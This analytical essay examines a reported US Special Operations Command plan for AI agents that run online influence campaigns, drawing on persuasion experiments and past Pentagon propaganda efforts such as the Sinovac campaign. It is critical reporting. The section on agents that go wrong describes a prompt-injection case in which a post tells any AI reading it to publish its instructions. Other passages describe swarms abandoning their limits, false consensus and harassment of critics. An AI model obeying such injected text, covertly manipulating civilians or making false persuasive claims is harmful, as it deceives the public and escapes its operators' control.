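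The reported campaigns and data collection are stronger evidence than GoLaxy's account of its own abilities, which may be partly a sales pitch. Barnes predicted that GoLaxy's posts "could drown out organic debate" once in use, but none of the reporting that The Intercept quotes measures whether GoLaxy changed anyone's mind. The Intercept also traces GoLaxy to a program for playing the board game Go, made by a firm called Beijing Thinker. Barnes treats GoLaxy as a company in its own right, so The Intercept may have confused two things with the same name.

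GoLaxy closely resembles what SOCOM wanted, but Benson and Goldstein drew a different conclusion from it. They called for government, universities and companies to work together to map and counter foreign AI propaganda, which The Intercept describes as a defensive program. A rival's use of AI propaganda shows that a country needs some response, but not that it should use AI propaganda itself.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, rejects the defensive label. She told The Intercept that offensive and defensive uses are "two sides of the same coin", and that the technology would let the military do exactly what its adversaries do. Her description fits the software, because an operator can switch an agent from rebutting a Russian lie about the port to rebutting the fish seller by changing a line of instructions.

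Her point shows that calling a system defensive offers no protection unless rules or technical limits confine it to defense. It does not show that the United States should do without such software, because armies own many things that serve for both attack and defense. SOCOM could have asked for agents that respond only to identified foreign campaigns, post only from labeled accounts, and leave individual critics alone. None of those limits appears in the passages that The Intercept quoted.

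## Would it work, and what harm could it do?

AI-written arguments do change minds, at least among people who agree to read them. Getting a foreign public to read them is harder, and the Pentagon's recent news sites seem to have drawn readers through paid advertising rather than clever software. Discovery could also do harm, because people who learn that the US military was behind one message may distrust the next, even if it is true.

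### What happens when people read it

In 2024 Josh Goldstein and colleagues reported in PNAS Nexus that language models could write text "nearly as persuasive for US audiences" as real covert propaganda from foreign campaigns, as The Intercept noted. That result is now dated, because researchers have moved on to studying whole conversations and the models have improved a great deal.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in Science, reports the largest of the newer experiments, in which 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 British participants. People rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. A typical chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group, and the most persuasive versions moved it by 15.9.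 Two of the models also wrote a single 200-word message. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for one model and 52% more for the other, so the message alone must have moved opinion by about seven points. A reply under a stranger's post is more like the single message than the conversation, unless the stranger answers.

The models persuaded mainly by supplying facts, or what looked like facts. Models told to argue from information moved opinion by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for those simply told to be persuasive, but they also became less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when told to rely on information, and almost 30% of claims in the most persuasive versions were wrong. The errors do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because a model told to make things up persuaded no better. A MISO unit could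 therefore insist on accuracy without necessarily losing much influence, but if it asked only for persuasion, the model would probably make false claims that no officer had chosen to make.

SOCOM also wanted to use information about its critics to tailor messages to them. In these experiments, giving the model a person's background and views added less than half a point. If private data helped no more than that, breaking into people's accounts to get it would bring little benefit. But the researchers used survey answers, not private mail, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that studies of personalization disagree, perhaps because they define it differently.

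Newer models have done better still. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human competitors who included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more. The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed, in messages of about 55 words, against debaters they had coached. On a social media feed, where replies are short, an agent might do no better in each exchange than a very good human writer, but it could hold thousands of exchanges at once.

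Participants were also bad at noticing errors. Whether they felt that their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is small, but the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Military planners care more about what people do than what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, with their names and email addresses, after a short chat. The chat raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. In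 the earlier port example, agents might therefore find it easier to get the port's supporters to a rally than to change the fish seller's mind.

### From a paid survey to a hostile feed

All these researchers paid people to take part. A participant who has agreed to a ten-minute chat will read a dense paragraph about tuition fees or nuclear weapons, but the fish seller can scroll past, block the account or ask her cousin what he thinks. She will also see replies from people who dislike the port, whereas participants in the experiments heard only from the chatbot. And she may suspect that a foreign military is writing to her.

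Most of the participants were also not much like SOCOM's audiences. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* cites work by Lin and colleagues in which AI persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, so the effect is not limited to Britain. But it may be weaker or stronger in a country at war or one where few people trust any official source.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments with 10,417 participants, in which chatbots were about as persuasive as videos by human advocates and real campaign advertisements. The researchers estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting voters to engage, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But they thought ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand. They used Claude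 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old. A current chatbot would probably persuade more of the people it reached, but a better model does little to get people to start talking to it.

Reach also varies much more than persuasiveness. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Better models may also add little to the persuasiveness of one-off messages. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 720 messages from 24 models and found that messages from the largest models were only slightly more persuasive than those from much smaller ones.

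There is less evidence from real campaigns, and most of it concerns output or audience rather than changed opinions. In a 2025 study in PNAS Nexus, Wack and colleagues examined a Russian-linked site that had adopted AI. Schroeder and colleagues cite the study for the finding that such tools can expand propaganda output without making it less credible. That helps the propagandist, but readers can find an article credible without changing their opinions. According to The Intercept, OpenAI said in May 2024 that covert campaigns from Iran, China and Russia had used its tools, but that none had been particularly successful.

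The best-measured failure of an influence operation is Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, which predates agentic AI. In that campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could remove some of the limits on such human-run efforts, such as cost and slow revision. Even if it does, producing content faster will not help much if an operation still reaches mostly the same small group.

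### The American record

The US military has run online influence campaigns before. In August 2022, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika, a company that analyzes online networks, described well over a hundred accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed. The accounts ran pro-Western campaigns, which the researchers linked to the Pentagon. DiResta (2026), in *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, recalls that she and her co-authors found fake people with AI-generated faces, front news outlets and coordinated posts. Some spread wild rumors, such as a claim that Afghan refugees' bodies had come back from Iran without their organs, but almost nobody engaged with any of the material.

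A month later the Washington Post reported that Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's policy chief, had ordered military commands to review their online influence work. DiResta writes that officials worried about the methods as well as the falsehoods, because fake personas could damage American credibility even when the information was true.

The Intercept's *These Middle Eastern News Sites Are Actually U.S. Government Propaganda Operations* (2026) covered two later sites, the Arabic-language Al-Fassel and the Farsi-language Pishtaz News. Both disclose their US government funding only behind an "About" link, and their Instagram accounts do not mention it. Experts thought the newscaster in one Al-Fassel video, who almost never blinked, was probably AI-generated. On X, Al-Fassel had about 2,400 followers and Pishtaz News had 132.

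Those low follower counts leave out most of the sites' audience. Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Atlantic Council, called the sites' reach lackluster, but DiResta traced seven related sites whose main X accounts had drawn more than 67 million views. The Spanish-language account of one site, Entorno Diario, got over 56 million views from 227 posts, while its English counterpart got 2,426 from 135. Views jumped into the millions and then fell back to almost nothing, a pattern that strongly suggests paid promotion. The defense contractor General Dynamics Information Technology was also running Google advertisements for all seven sites.

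The Pentagon appears to have bought its audience, and the view counts alone do not show that anyone changed their mind. Some readers argued back. Users asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, to check Entorno Diario's claims about 31 times, and one asked who was paying for the post. Across the whole network, DiResta found only one user who correctly identified the US government as the funder, and Grok never did so in the replies she read. She checked 42 promoted articles and found one major factual error. The slant came from which stories the site chose and how it connected them, so a fact-checking agent like one that SOCOM's system might include would pass most of these articles.

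La Tilde, a site aimed at Latin America, is closer to SOCOM's own work. *The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America* (The Intercept, 2026) reports that, according to a defense official, the site is a messaging platform for Special Operations Command South, which runs special forces missions in the region. That command's spokesman responded with the site's own statement that it receives US government funding and declined to say more. US Southern Command, which oversees American forces in the region, denied any involvement. A detection program classified several articles, in both English and Spanish, as partly or wholly machine-written. Such programs make mistakes, so this is better evidence that AI wrote some of the site than that it wrote most of it.

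The generated content for the website La Tilde was poor. A promotional video showed a newspaper with a gibberish headline, and an illustration of the White House left out several columns. These failings suggest that a military contractor might use AI carelessly. But nothing in the reporting suggests that La Tilde has agents that answer posts or adapt to readers, so it is only weak evidence of what the system in the 2025 request could do.

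### When the campaign gets out

In the worst American case, the Defense Department secretly ran a social media campaign against China's Sinovac Covid vaccine, which the World Health Organization considered safe and effective. The campaign, which Reuters revealed in 2024, needed no AI agents. Its posts called the vaccine fake. According to The Intercept, the department feared the vaccine would draw Asian countries closer to China, and General Jonathan Braga, then in charge of special operations in the Pacific, had pressed for the campaign.

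A campaign like this can do harm in two ways. If it persuades people, some of them go without protection from a disease. If it fails and someone exposes it, people have a reason to doubt the next health warning from an American source. Software that made the posts more convincing would increase the first harm without reducing the second.

Propaganda also reaches people it wasn't meant to fool. The Intercept found articles from Al-Fassel cited in an academic journal, in an annual report by Sweden's state defense research agency and in Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia. A user posted another Al-Fassel article on an American conservative message board. The source material that SOCOM wanted its AI agents to write could end up in the same places.

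Openness might reduce the damage from discovery, and disclosing the use of AI may not make the campaign less persuasive. Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI. They did not test a chatbot that introduced itself as a US military program, which would probably put off more people. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that people read before the conversation, and in one study added the chatbot's specific motives. It found that such warnings offer some protection. A rival or a local newspaper could issue one as soon as it discovered the campaign.

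### Does AI make propaganda stupider?

Current models out-argue champion debaters, so Brooking's 2025 remark to The Intercept that AI "tends to make these campaigns stupider, not more effective" now looks wrong about the writing. La Tilde's garbled pictures reflect cheap tools and careless editing more than the limits of the technology. Crude material can also attract an audience. *AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos* (McNeil, 2026) described AI-made cartoons mocking American failure, and Brooking later said that the United States could learn from Iran, whose quickly made AI content had caught the internet's attention.

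His claim is more plausible if he meant the campaigns as a whole. When text costs almost nothing, a unit can fill a website without having anything to say to its readers, and nobody has to ask whether the site is worth running. Brooking suggested that commanders may keep such sites partly to have something to point to when asked what they are doing about Iran. A better model would not change that incentive. He does acknowledge that AI lets operators switch targets and topics much faster.

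Brooking also warned that planners working on a complex, little-studied country would rely on AI that would produce the answers they wanted. He offered no test of this, but the weak results of simulations for poorly documented countries lend it some support. In the port example, a planner who already favors the jobs theme might ask the simulated townspeople about it, get the expected answer, and never learn that people in the real town care more about the fish market. Newer models may be less prone to flattery, but the gap in local data would remain.

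### Agents that go wrong

Khlaaf also told The Intercept that researchers had shown how easily outsiders can compromise agents and divert their behavior, so SOCOM's campaigns might publish unintended material.

SOCOM's design would be unusually open to such an attack, because its agents would have to read whatever their opponents wrote. A language model receives both its operator's instructions and the posts it is analyzing as text, and can treat a post as an instruction. If the journalist investigating the port suspected that a machine was answering her, she could add a line to her next post telling any AI that reads it to publish its instructions. An agent that complied would expose the operation. A hostile intelligence service could more subtly steer the agents into insulting the local government.

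A stronger model may be tricked by hostile text less often, but at ten thousand replies a day, even rare failures will happen. SOCOM could use separate agents for reading and posting, or have a person approve each message, but replies would be slower.

The system could publish something unintended even if nobody attacks it. In the persuasion experiments, models made more false claims when given an ordinary instruction to use information. Schroeder and colleagues also raise the possibility that large groups of agents could develop their own norms and abandon the limits their designers set, either spontaneously or because an adversary pushes them. A small, closely watched team of agents would be less exposed to this risk.

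### Soldiers, civilians and false crowds

Andrew Lohn, a former National Security Council official, thinks the level of concern should depend on who is deceived and about what. He told The Intercept that he would not much mind if foreign soldiers wrongly expected a raid by helicopter on Wednesday instead of by boat on Tuesday. Armies have long misled each other this way, and the deception lasts only until the raid.

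The vaccine campaign falls on the civilian side of Lohn's distinction, as does most of what SOCOM described. SOCOM wanted to answer posts, suppress arguments and model whole societies, all of which mainly concern civilians. The quoted request would also allow the agents to deceive enemy troops, but it does not limit them to that. Lohn's distinction applies however good the software is, though better software makes the civilian cases more serious.

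The critics' least tested argument is that a swarm of agents could create a false consensus. Schroeder and colleagues fear this would work because people adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think. No single post would have to be very persuasive, so experiments with one chatbot and one listener neither confirm nor refute the idea. They say the harm depends partly on whether platforms reward coordinated posting. Newer models have strengthened the argument by making varied, convincing personas easier to produce. Reaching an audience is still an obstacle, because platforms can demand verification and remove accounts.

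The Pentagon seems to have moved away from fake personas since 2022. DiResta found that the newer sites relied on advertisements for promotion and did not appear to use fake personas. If SOCOM built agents that posed as local people, it would return, with much better tools, to the method that embarrassed the department.

Such a swarm could also do harm without persuading anyone. Schroeder and colleagues warn that tailored abuse from thousands of artificial personas could drive journalists and dissidents out of public life before anyone realized the personas were fake. SOCOM did not ask for harassment in the passages The Intercept quoted, but it did ask for software that would find its critics, study them and write to each one. After a few weeks of such replies, the journalist at the port might stop asking questions, whether or not the replies persuaded her readers.
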